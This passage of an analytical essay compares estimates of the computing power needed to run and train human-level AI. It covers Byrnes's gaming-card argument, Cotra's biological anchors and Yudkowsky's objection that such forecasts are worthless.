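| After dividing by about 100 for a sensible implementation | – | 10^11–10^12 |

Byrnes's cut to the number of synapses is the best supported. He traces the figure of 10^15 synapses to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation that rounded several numbers up and assumed every neuron has the thousands of synapses found on one large type. His choice of 1 FLOP per spike is more speculative, because it draws on a model in which the branches of a neuron mostly perform logical ANDs and ORs, and he suspects that real neurons do other things too.

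Byrnes acknowledges that he gives no justification for the factor of 100. His upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s doesn't depend on it, but the margin for error does. Without the factor, the card's peak of 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s is slightly below that bound, while with it the card is 80 to 800 times faster than necessary. Someone who rejects all his reductions and keeps Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would conclude that about 12 cards running at full speed are needed.

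Byrnes supports the factor with an analogy. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator's chip doing the multiplication. The simulation is orders of magnitude slower because the laptop has to track thousands of parts. He thinks simulating neurons would be similarly wasteful, and that programmers who understood the brain's learning method would implement it directly.

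In December 2025 he added the Super Nintendo emulators as an example. The article he cites also describes a program that simulates every transistor in old game machines. In 2011 the fastest PC available couldn't run even *Pong*, a 1972 game, at full speed this way.

The analogies show that detailed simulation can take a lot of computing, but not that a sensible program needs less computing than the original device. Even the rough Super Nintendo emulators needed a processor about eight times as fast as the console's. The calculator analogy is more favourable to Byrnes, because a laptop has built-in circuits for multiplication. Whether a graphics card has anything comparable for thinking depends on the algorithm, which is unknown. There is also some risk of double counting, because a model that uses 1 FLOP per spike already leaves out nearly all the detail of a real neuron.

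Byrnes has a higher opinion of the brain's design than Yudkowsky does. He expects that leaving out irrelevant functions such as smell would only about halve the computing power needed, and when he hears a proposal for a better design, he usually concludes that the brain already works that way or does something better. He expects a larger reduction from the change of hardware. For example, he regards the whole cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, as a huge workaround for slow nerve signals.

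### Whether the memory fits

A card that is fast enough also needs enough memory to hold what the AI knows. At Moravec's one byte per synapse, the brain's 100 trillion synapses would require about four thousand times the RTX 4090's 24 GB. Byrnes originally argued that they store only about 10 GB of information.

He reached this figure by comparing people with GPT-3. He guessed that GPT-3 would still work reasonably well if compressed to 100 GB, and that it would hold about 100 times as much vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any person. By that estimate, a person holds about 1 GB of such knowledge. He guessed that it takes up about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex should hold about 10 GB. As a check, 10 GB is what someone would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seemed to him rather a lot.

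That works out to a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes attributes this to synapses also doing calculations, so a single fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. The visual cortex probably also has to learn to detect edges separately for each part of the visual field, while a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

The card can read 1,000 GB from its memory every second, so it could go through 10 GB of knowledge 100 times a second. Byrnes doubts that an AI would need to. People often have to be reminded of things they know, which suggests that most of a person's memory is inactive at any moment.

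Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the efficiency of the brain, objected to a draft of this argument. As Byrnes understood him, compressed memory takes more computing to use, so an estimate can't combine the compressed size of the brain's knowledge with the low operation count of the uncompressed brain. Cannell himself estimated that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards, because of memory rather than speed.

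A comment on the published post gives figures for this. The card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so in a dense layout most of the card's work would be multiplying by zero, and the requirement would rise from 10^14 to about 10^17 FLOP/s. Running a single copy of the AI also requires fetching roughly one byte from memory for each operation, or 10^14 bytes per second. The card can supply 10^12, so about 100 cards would be needed.

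Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimated that a brain-sized network needs 68,000 GB of memory, which would take about 960 data-centre cards and cost perhaps $50 million in total. His estimate of the arithmetic needed is too high, because it assumes that every connection is active 1,000 times a second. His memory figure doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does assume that a program needs one stored number for each synapse, which Byrnes rejects.

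Byrnes answered Cannell by comparing the brain with GPT-3. He argued that if compact storage made a system need much more computing, GPT-3 should need much more per thought than the brain. He estimated that it needs about a tenth as much, based on 3×10^11 FLOP for a forward and backward pass and 3×10^12 FLOP for 0.3 seconds of activity in a tenth of the cortex. A commenter put the GPT-3 figure at 8×10^11, which makes the two about equal within the uncertainty. That is still evidence against a very large penalty for compact storage, but only if one pass through GPT-3 does about as much useful cognitive work as 0.3 seconds of that brain activity. Another commenter thought Byrnes had assumed his conclusion by supposing that a 2022 language model already contains everything human language ability requires.

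In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. A reader had reminded him of memory savants such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text alone might come to 3 GB after good compression, and Peek also memorised phone books, which compress badly. Byrnes therefore raised his limit for the brain from 10 GB to 100 GB. He also conceded that he had confused useful knowledge with storage capacity. A learning system may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be right. He left the 75% and 85% figures unchanged, saying he had already allowed for error and had lowered both slightly after hearing from Cannell.

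The 75% should probably have come down a little. At 10 GB, the AI's knowledge fits on the card with room to spare. At 100 GB, it would need five cards, or the PC would have to keep most of it in slower memory and fetch it when needed. That may work if most knowledge is inactive, but the 75% now depends on that argument, which was only extra support at 10 GB. The 85% is safer, because a PC from 2033 should have more memory and the AI may run at a fifth of human speed.

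Peek is weak evidence about what intelligence requires. He shows that a brain can store a library, but most capable people never do, and the commenter who brought him up noted that Peek drew few connections between what he had read. The second correction matters more because Byrnes believes a real AGI must keep learning while it runs, so it would need at least some of the spare capacity too. He answers that fewer than 1% of spikes have to do with updating those unlikely hypotheses, but that is another guess.

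He puts a different worry first in his own list of ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. Researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computing, make up for it with brute force, and still not have found it several years later. His second worry is unknown unknowns, and his third is that he may be confused about memory and an AGI may need 10,000 to 100,000 GB.

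### The Metaculus forecast

The Metaculus median of 3×10^17 FLOP/s is about 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound. Part of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since passing the Metaculus test by brute force could take a huge model. The wording may also have pushed the answers up. Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asked Metaculus forecasters a question of this kind and counted full brain emulation as one way of reaching human level, so anyone who expected emulation to come first had good reason to name a very large number.

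Byrnes found only one specific argument for a high number in the discussion. It came from Anthony Aguirre, who would be surprised if the brain's computing were more than a couple of orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit. Taken literally, with Carlsmith's ceiling of 7×10^21 FLOP/s, this implies at least about 7×10^19 FLOP/s, roughly 200 times the median. Byrnes replied that nerve fibres spend a lot of energy moving signals, which isn't computation. If the brain were close to the limit, each spike in the cortex would have to do the equivalent of millions of FLOP of unavoidable work.

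The gap comes partly from definitions, but also from different estimates of how much computing each synapse does. The researcher known as davidad argued for the equivalent of 1,000 FLOP per second for each synapse, whereas Byrnes's figure was about 1. With 10^14 synapses, davidad's figure gives 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain itself, close to the Metaculus median.

### Training on a home computer

A home computer that can run an AGI may not be able to train one. Byrnes estimates that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for people than for language models. At 10^14 FLOP/s, running an AGI for a year takes about 3×10^21 FLOP. If training takes 20 times as much, it needs 6×10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of what GPT-3 took. If it takes Karnofsky's "several hundred million" times as much as a year of running, it needs around 10^30 FLOP.

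Byrnes admits he has no great explanation for the difference. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI, has argued that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, and that evolution cut this short because people die of other things first. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. He thinks the brain's memory is too small for that much learning, and that people's skills plateau much earlier than Shulman's argument would predict. He prefers the explanation that different algorithms need different amounts of computation, which doesn't help anyone predict the ratio for an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

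By June 2025, Byrnes had decided that something like one gaming card would be enough both to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it (Byrnes 2025, *Foom & Doom 1*). He expects that large language models will never reach human level and that a "brain-like" system, which learns the way the human cortex does, will replace them. He estimates that training this system will take 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4's 2×10^25 FLOP, or 2×10^22 FLOP. An RTX 4090 would need seven or eight years for that at the speed used here, but Byrnes speaks of "many months", so he must be assuming faster, less precise arithmetic or a smaller total. He expects researchers to use about ten data-centre cards in practice, which would finish in a little over three weeks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s each.

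The new essay also applies the estimate to an earlier stage of development. Byrnes's 2023 estimate was for an AI that researchers had refined for about three years. In the 2025 essay, he expects the new kind of AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, with 0 to 30 person-years of work after it first does anything impressive. Researchers would therefore have to find most of the efficiency improvements before anyone else noticed the AI.

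Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this step in his reply. He expects early versions of any new method to be inefficient and to become useful first on very large clusters. An AI might initially need 1,000 times more compute than a human lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. He thinks someone will use a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. For comparison, he estimates from AlphaGo Zero that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play at Go takes 30 to 300 times more compute, even though the game provides perfect feedback.

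Another commenter supported him by arguing that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so partial versions of the brain's method should be useful too. Someone replied that this doesn't hold for people who copy a finished design. The modern steam engine developed from cruder engines that worked, but a copy of it may not run until the last part is in place.

Byrnes has kept to his position, arguing in a note added in July 2026 that the long series of efficiency gains in language models came from their dependence on data and compute, and that brain-like systems won't share that dependence. Greenblatt's objection is mostly about what the first systems will need, so Byrnes could be wrong about those and still be right that one card will eventually be enough.

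## Estimating training compute from biological anchors

Byrnes and Cotra start from similar estimates of the brain's computing power, but the training estimate Cotra considers most likely, 3×10^34 FLOP, is more than a trillion times Byrnes's. Byrnes expects a new algorithm that learns about as quickly as a child, while Cotra assumes the neural networks of 2020, which need far more experience. Most of her method is for estimating how much more.

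### One estimate from start to finish

Cotra uses the same formula for most of her estimates:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the system performs in each "subjective second", a second of experience at human speed. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of pieces of feedback that a system with P parameters needs, and H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that go into each piece.

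Her long-horizon estimate is the easiest to follow. She sets F at 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, because engineers tend to do worse than nature.

Cotra next estimates the number of parameters. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network runs, and Cotra thinks a network working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. She bases that second range on how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and how quickly they react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so the system would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She expects researchers to keep the number down because more parameters require more data, and she settles on about 3×10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.

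For the data, she uses a scaling law based on existing systems, with K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8. A system with 3×10^14 parameters would then need about 6.5×10^14 pieces of feedback, or roughly two per parameter. At a horizon of one subjective year, which is 3.2×10^7 seconds, the total is

10^16 × 3.2×10^7 × 6.5×10^14 ≈ 2×10^38 FLOP.

That is 650 trillion years of experience. Cotra's own median is about 10^38. She works with whole probability distributions, so her medians needn't equal the product of the central values. The two differ more for short horizons. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the same calculation gives 2×10^32, about 20 times her reported median.

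The scaling law has the most direct evidence behind it because it comes from trained systems, but Cotra has to extend it to a system about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (DeepMind, 2022) found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, rather than to their 0.8th power. Commenting on a 2022 post by nostalgebraist, the AI researcher Jacob Hilton calculated that this would make the training compute for a system 100,000 times larger than current ones ten times what Cotra estimated. For a system 1,700 times larger, the same reasoning adds a factor of about four, which is small beside the other uncertainties.

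### The six anchors

Three of Cotra's six anchors use this calculation and differ only in horizon length. The other three start from a human lifetime, the human genome and the history of evolution. She weights each anchor by her probability that it describes the least compute that would be enough with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
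| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback about every 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback about every 9 hours | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback about once a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
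| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Other accounts give different numbers. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) lists all six anchors but puts the three horizon anchors at 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36, one to two orders of magnitude below Cotra's medians. Alexander's later essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, counts five anchors and puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists the same figure, from a separate calculation by the researcher Ege Erdil, alongside Cotra's 10^41.

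The lifetime anchor is the closest to Byrnes's view. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplies this by about 1,000, which brings the median to 10^27 FLOP. She does so partly because existing systems already needed far more experience than a person gets (AlphaStar had the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft). She then removes the amounts of compute that companies could already have afforded, which cuts about 30% of the distribution and moves the median to 10^28. She gives the anchor a weight of only 5% because, if it were right, the market would have been badly undervaluing AI companies in 2020.

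The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through short genomes that build brains, rather than through all possible brains, and that researchers might be able to do the same. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so the system would have 7.5×10^8 parameters, several hundred thousand times fewer than in the horizon anchors. *Biological Anchors* objects that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, and that most of a genome has nothing to do with intelligence.

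Cotra has a better objection, because it resembles a test. She estimates that in 2020 it would have cost about $200 million to train an ordinary network, smaller than a mouse's brain, to learn new video games as fast as a person does. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. If the number of parameters in the genome were what mattered, the same training would have cost only two or three million dollars, and somebody would probably have managed it, but nobody had, despite various attempts. She still gives the anchor a weight of 10%, mainly as a rough guide to how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons.

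### Why the horizon is so uncertain

Horizon length is the input Cotra is least sure about. She considers everything from one second to several years plausible.

Her argument for a long horizon starts with how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 read the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language. A transformative system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and she doubts that researchers can write such a learning method by hand. They would have to train a system until it developed its own, which is called meta-learning. Animals' learning methods evolved this way, and the difference between two slightly different learners showed only in how well they survived and reproduced, which took months or years. So she treats a horizon of months or years as the "naive" default.

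She also gives several reasons why the horizon could be much shorter. Adults praise children for brushing their teeth long before the benefits appear, and people could reward an AI's individual steps in the same way. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, because it was so good at fighting that its mediocre strategy didn't matter much.

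Most useful work needs a mixture of quick and slow skills, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In Cotra's simple model of this, a fraction q of the training examples goes to skills that take one second, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next-longest skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Nobody has measured q for a transformative task, and it isn't obvious that skills divide up this neatly.

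*What Happened With Bio Anchors* argues that later evidence rules out the shortest horizon. According to measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and some that take hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished system can do, while Cotra's horizon is the time between pieces of feedback in training. If a system trained on very quick feedback could do hours of useful work, that would support a short horizon. Under the short-horizon anchor, transformative AI also needs about 10^31 FLOP of training compute, so a system trained on much less could fall short of transformative AI without refuting the anchor.

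### The penalty for being worse than nature

The factor of ten between the brain and the machine is small compared with the range of horizons, which vary by a factor of a billion, but F affects the result twice, because a system that does more computation also has more parameters and so needs more data. In Cotra's formula, making F ten times larger multiplies training compute by about 60.

The penalty draws on Christiano's comparisons of human technology with biology. A dialysis machine uses about 170 watts on average, while kidneys do the same job on perhaps half a watt. Solar panels capture sunlight slightly more efficiently than leaves do, but take something like 10,000 times as long to recover the energy used to make them. If the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, Nvidia's V100 AI chip performs ten to a hundred times fewer operations per watt than the brain does.

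A solar panel can be better or much worse than a leaf depending on what one measures, and the result depends just as much on which artefact one chooses. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on AI forecasting, compared flying machines with flying animals by mass carried times distance travelled per unit of energy. The Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone, did about a hundred times better than the wandering albatross, the most efficient animal in the comparison. A survey of aircraft could have led Cotra to adjust the estimate in the machine's favour.

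David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's blog, raised a more basic problem in 2026. Alexander repeated it in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed it. Cotra's penalty is supposed to describe the machine-learning algorithms of 2020, but most of her comparisons have little to do with machine learning. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that they would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or 20 years later.

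It matters because Cotra assumes that algorithms improve from 2020 onwards, halving the compute requirement every two to three years. Suppose someone in 2000 had applied the same penalty to the algorithms of that year. Twenty years of halving at her rate would cut the requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so the earlier forecaster would have predicted a much lower requirement for 2020 than Cotra did, based on the same evidence about kidneys and leaves.

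The chip is the exception, because chips changed a great deal in those years. A Celeron processor in 2000 performed about 500 million operations a second on 20 watts, and the V100 performs thousands of times more per watt. But the penalty is meant to estimate how many operations a machine needs to match a brain, and a more efficient chip only reduces the energy each operation takes.

Schneider-Joseph's criticism doesn't apply to every part of the estimate. The data requirement and the ratio of computation to parameters come from real neural networks. Cotra also compared the AI systems of her time with animals, and the result would have been different in 2000. According to *Biological Anchors*, she judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive. Alexander had no idea what that meant, since bees don't play StarCraft. Cotra's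 comparison is hard to make precise, but it is about the right subject, unlike Christiano's precise ones.

Schneider-Joseph quotes Cotra as estimating that machines are about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, plus or minus one. But Cotra applies only one order of magnitude in her final calculation. Using 2.5 would raise the medians of the three horizon anchors by a factor of about 500.

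### Nematodes and the cost of a world

Cotra's evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds, and she estimates that their nervous systems together performed about 10^25 FLOP each second. Multiplying the two gives about 10^41 FLOP.

The 10^25 comes from nematodes, tiny worms with around 7,500 synapses each. Cotra estimates that about 10^21 of them are alive at any time and gives each one 10^4 FLOP/s. On her figures, the seven billion people alive when she wrote add up to 7×10^24 FLOP/s, or 70% of the nematodes' total, so Alexander's description of every other animal as a rounding error isn't true of the present. She makes worms the typical ancestor because humans were much rarer for most of history, while the number of tiny animals probably stayed about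 the same. This is an assumption about past populations, and she says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

A critic who answered Alexander's 2026 essay argues that what individual nematodes computed had no bearing on how humans evolved, so a total of evolution's computation that comes mostly from nematodes can't be used to estimate what intelligence requires. Alexander had already given the usual reply in *Biological Anchors*, where he treats the total as irrelevant except as an extreme upper bound. If evolution produced human intelligence with 10^21 worms included in the total, an equally good search with fewer worms would need less computation.

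Cotra agrees that researchers could probably do better than evolution. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than evolution performed in a second, so if training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Natural populations were also larger than a search for intelligence would need, and survival was a noisy test of ability. She nevertheless leaves the anchor at 10^41 as "an easy fudge", partly to allow for any computation she has missed, such as computation in organisms before they had neurons.

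The upper-bound reply doesn't work against a cost that the bound leaves out. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, and Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, both objected that neurons evolved in response to an environment, so anyone who reran evolution would have to simulate the environment too. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates of what that would add:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Cotra's original anchor | 10^41 FLOP |
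| Adding a simulated environment, following Sempere | 5×10^27 to at least 4×10^29 FLOP extra |
| Erdil's calculation from the energy Earth receives from the Sun | 10^45 FLOP |
| Simulating every molecule on Earth | 10^60 FLOP |
| Allowing for the chance that evolution on Earth was lucky | Up to six orders of magnitude more |

The low end of Sempere's range is about what it would take to run one copy of the video game *Minecraft* for 10^16 seconds. That is negligible next to 10^41, whereas a molecular simulation would make the neurons negligible. (The last row of the table reflects the fact that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to do the calculation. Most planets might need many more attempts.)

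A commenter who discussed Sempere's objection tried to estimate how good an environment could be simulated within the existing compute budget. If the nervous systems take 10^25 FLOP for each simulated second, another 4×10^24 for the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that gives each 10 m × 10 m plot about 10^12 FLOP/s, as much as a decent graphics card, which might be enough for a detailed physical world. But it leaves only a few thousand FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings, and giving every worm its own modest graphics card would increase the total by about seven orders of magnitude.

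Nobody knows how much detail a simulated world would need to produce intelligent life. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that could, and concluded that the search defeated the purpose of the anchor. The anchor is appealing because evolution really happened. Once somebody replaces the real Earth with an imaginary one that takes less compute to simulate, the estimate is for a process that only might have produced intelligent life.

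They also adjusted Erdil's calculation, which had converted energy into computation at the Landauer limit, an efficiency no organism reaches. They got 2×10^40 FLOP using the energy efficiency of the human body instead, and 6×10^40 FLOP using that of the human brain, both slightly below Cotra's figure. This agreement confirms Cotra's figure less than it seems to, because the brain-based result depends on the same uncertain estimate of how much the brain computes.

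How much this matters depends on how the anchor is used. It has only 10% of the weight in Cotra's forecast, and the commenter thought that adding six orders of magnitude to it would barely change the overall result. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, cut the weight to 3% because he considered evolutionary algorithms inefficient. But Sempere found the anchor convincing as a ceiling, which gives people who doubt everything else in the report a reason to expect AI this century. Leaving out some of the required computation is a serious problem for that use.

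### How the errors combine

Estimates that multiply several rough guesses can be surprisingly good. The critic who objected to the nematodes explains why. Suppose an estimate multiplies five factors, and each is wrong by a factor of 2, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the errors go in random directions, some of them offset each other and the typical total error is

√5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.67 orders of magnitude,

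or a factor of about 4.7. If all five go the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of 2^5, which is 32.

The critic's own example came closer to the bad case. The critic estimated that the United States has about 6,000 car dealerships, when it has around 60,000. The critic had probably assumed too many salespeople per dealership and too little time per sale, and both mistakes lowered the estimate.

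Cotra's inputs are much less certain than the number of people in a car showroom. If five independent inputs are each off by a factor of ten rather than two, the total error is typically a factor of about 170, and 100,000 in the worst case. Her inputs also aren't independent. The brain figure determines both the running compute and the number of parameters, so the errors it causes in the two don't cancel out.

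This arithmetic doesn't help if one of the factors doesn't correspond to anything in how the system is trained, however accurate the others are. In Cotra's formula, the horizon length, H, is the input most likely to have this problem. If a system learns most of what it needs by predicting text and the rest in a quite different way, no single value of H describes its training.

### Whether the extreme anchors cancel

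Averaging six anchors would reduce these errors if the anchors were independent estimates of the same quantity. If each were typically wrong by a factor of ten, their geometric mean would typically be wrong by a factor of only about 2.6.

The six anchors are rival hypotheses. If a lifetime's worth of computation is enough, the evolution anchor is wrong by many orders of magnitude, and averaging the two gives a number that neither predicts. Cotra instead uses the weights to mix the six distributions into one, which suits rival hypotheses because the result stays wide when they disagree. The anchors are also less independent than their variety suggests, since five of the six use Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power.

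In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander defends the result by pointing out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He finds the medium-horizon anchor most plausible, and it is close to the average, so removing all the others barely changes the forecast. Cotra's medians support this. Without the 10% for "none of these", the weighted average of their exponents is about 34.6, or 4×10^34 FLOP, which is close to the medium-horizon figure of 3×10^34.

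That balance comes from the weights, though, which Cotra chose by judgement. She puts 35% on the three anchors below the medium horizon, and 35% on the two above it and "none of these" combined. With equal weight on both sides, the middle of the distribution was bound to fall near the medium-horizon anchor. Alexander himself isn't sure whether the cancelling shows that the method works or was just good luck.

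The critic doesn't accept the defence that the low and high extremes cancel out, and imagines an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth next year. In the economist's low scenario Christ returns and all work ends, and in the high one aliens arrive with advanced technology. The two may balance, but a prime minister who saw them would stop trusting the 2.5%. The critic argues that the nematodes similarly show that Cotra's process was no longer grounded in reality, so the middle anchors it produced deserve no trust either.

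This goes too far. Cotra gives reasons for her two extreme anchors, says why she doubts them and gives them only 15% of the weight combined. The medium-horizon anchor doesn't use the nematode calculation, so readers can judge it separately. A better reason to distrust that anchor is that it depends on a guess about horizon length, which could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Removing the extreme anchors would leave the median where it was but make very low and very high requirements look much less likely. The weight given to the lifetime anchor therefore matters a great deal when estimating the chance that AI needs less than 10^30 FLOP, even though it hardly affects the median.

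### What a sensitivity analysis would show

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how much the answer moves. Cotra's formula makes a rough version easy. The ranges below are those she or her sources consider plausible, except in the last row, which uses the 2022 finding about data.

| Input | Range | Change in training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon length | 1 second to 32 years | 9 orders of magnitude |
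| The brain's computing power | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | About 7 |
| Penalty compared with nature | 10 to 1,000 | About 3.6 |
| FLOP per parameter per second | 0.1 to 1,000 | About 3.2 |
| How data grows with parameters | 0.8th power to direct proportion | About 0.6 |

Work on the first two rows would therefore narrow the estimate the most. A better scaling law would barely narrow it, although the scaling law is the easiest of the five to study.

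Turning the compute requirement into a date requires other inputs. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander changed several of them at once. He gave the genome anchor no weight and the other five 20% each, cut the share of national income that anyone would spend on training from 1% to 0.1%, and lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%. He also made algorithms improve faster and the price of computing fall more slowly. The median date moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much.

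But some of his changes make the date earlier and others make it later, so the small total effect could mean that the inputs matter a lot but happen to offset each other. He would have had to change the inputs separately to find out which ones matter.

Rates of progress deserve the most suspicion in such a test because the effect of an error in them grows with time. A compute requirement that halves every three years falls by three orders of magnitude in 30 years, while one that halves every 18 months falls by six. This difference of three orders of magnitude is almost as large as the effect of varying the penalty across its whole range, and it would double after 60 years.

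Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident here. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* quotes his objection that Cotra treated core variables such as the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". Her forecast includes a wide range of possible compute requirements, but she treats the rates of progress towards them as known. The range of dates is therefore too narrow, even if she is right about how uncertain the requirement is.

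Cotra published a conservative and an aggressive forecast alongside her best guess, and a spreadsheet that lets readers enter their own rates. These show how different rates would change the forecast, but not how likely those rates are, so the probabilities in the main forecast don't account for uncertainty about the rates. Alexander thinks that if she had given the rates probability distributions too, a formal sensitivity analysis could have shown that they were crucial, and she would have put a higher probability on very early dates.

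## Whether unknown algorithms make the estimates worthless

Hobbhahn and Alexander wanted Cotra to treat the pace of algorithmic progress as uncertain. Yudkowsky thinks people know so little about it that her estimate is worthless however she treats it. In his 2021 essay with the imaginary Moravec, he advises discarding the whole model and complains that its alternative calculations only make readers trust it more.

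### Three factors and one graph

His argument has five steps:

1. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and a function that gives the compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge.
2. Available computing power follows a steady line on a graph, so forecasters can extend it.
3. Nobody can graph the growth of knowledge, and about the function "we know almost nothing".
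4. Ignorance of any one of the three is enough to spoil the predicted date.
5. Biology doesn't fill the gap, because it describes what evolution needed, and evolution works very differently from engineers.

He does expect AGI eventually. Available compute rises and the requirement falls as knowledge grows, so at some point there must be enough. To show why this doesn't give a date, he uses a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could say when the world would be in danger without knowing today's minimum.

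The fourth step is too strong as stated, because ignorance comes in degrees. Someone who could narrow today's minimum IQ to a 60-point range could name a 90-year period, which is vague but still informative. Yudkowsky replies that if forecasters spread their bets widely enough, one of them may be right by coincidence. That is a fair warning about crediting such a range afterwards, but it doesn't make the range wrong.

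The fifth step depends on how much AI methods change. In 1988 a chess programmer wrote a search program and ran it, so Moravec had no reason to add a huge separate amount of computing power for training. Even in 2007, the entry that won that year's round of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine learning contest, averaged the predictions of 107 models. Its makers had no standard way to get better results by putting the same computing power into one larger model. Yudkowsky expects changes of this size to continue. The first AGI might include a large part that isn't a neural network, in which case Cotra's figures for parameters and training examples would describe something the AGI doesn't have.

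### The comparison with 20 watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. A Celeron processor already drew that much in 2000. Yudkowsky thinks such a prediction looks absurd only because people know how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, and he expects that comparing their computation would look just as hopeless to someone who knew.

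In a reply to the essay, Karnofsky wrote that he would take a power-based estimate seriously if, among other things, machines were only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's use of computation than its use of power.

Karnofsky is right that computation is a better guide than energy use, since a more efficient chip saves energy but not operations. The 20-watt comparison shows that two systems can use the same resource in unrelated ways, but Yudkowsky needs evidence about actual tasks to show that this is true of computation. The evidence from chess mostly favours him.

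### Whether the argument also defeats his own claim

Two of Yudkowsky's premises count against his confident claim that a machine can match a human with less computation than the brain uses. If almost nothing is known about how the computation required depends on knowledge, it is hard to see how he can know that it eventually falls below the brain's level. And if brains and machines use computation too differently to compare, that also undermines his claim, which compares them.

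In his essay, an invented heckler accuses him of hypocrisy on the first point. He answers that how far the requirement can fall is a separate question from what it is in a given year. His general arguments about how far it can fall, based on serial speed, precision and the inefficiency of biology, all point in the same direction. He also thinks experience teaches people which surprises to expect. He would consider it an ordinary surprise if slow chemical changes inside neurons turned out to do a lot of intensive computation, but a bizarre one if the brain turned out to be the most efficient general intelligence possible.

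This answers the first problem well, because we can know roughly where a curve ends without knowing its path, but it doesn't solve the second. If we can infer from the brain that a certain amount of computing is more than enough for a good enough design, then biology is evidence about the function, and Carlsmith can use it in the same way. So Yudkowsky's case has to be narrower than his fifth step suggests. Biology may set an upper limit on the computing AI will eventually need, but it is little help in estimating what AI will need in 2030 or 2040.

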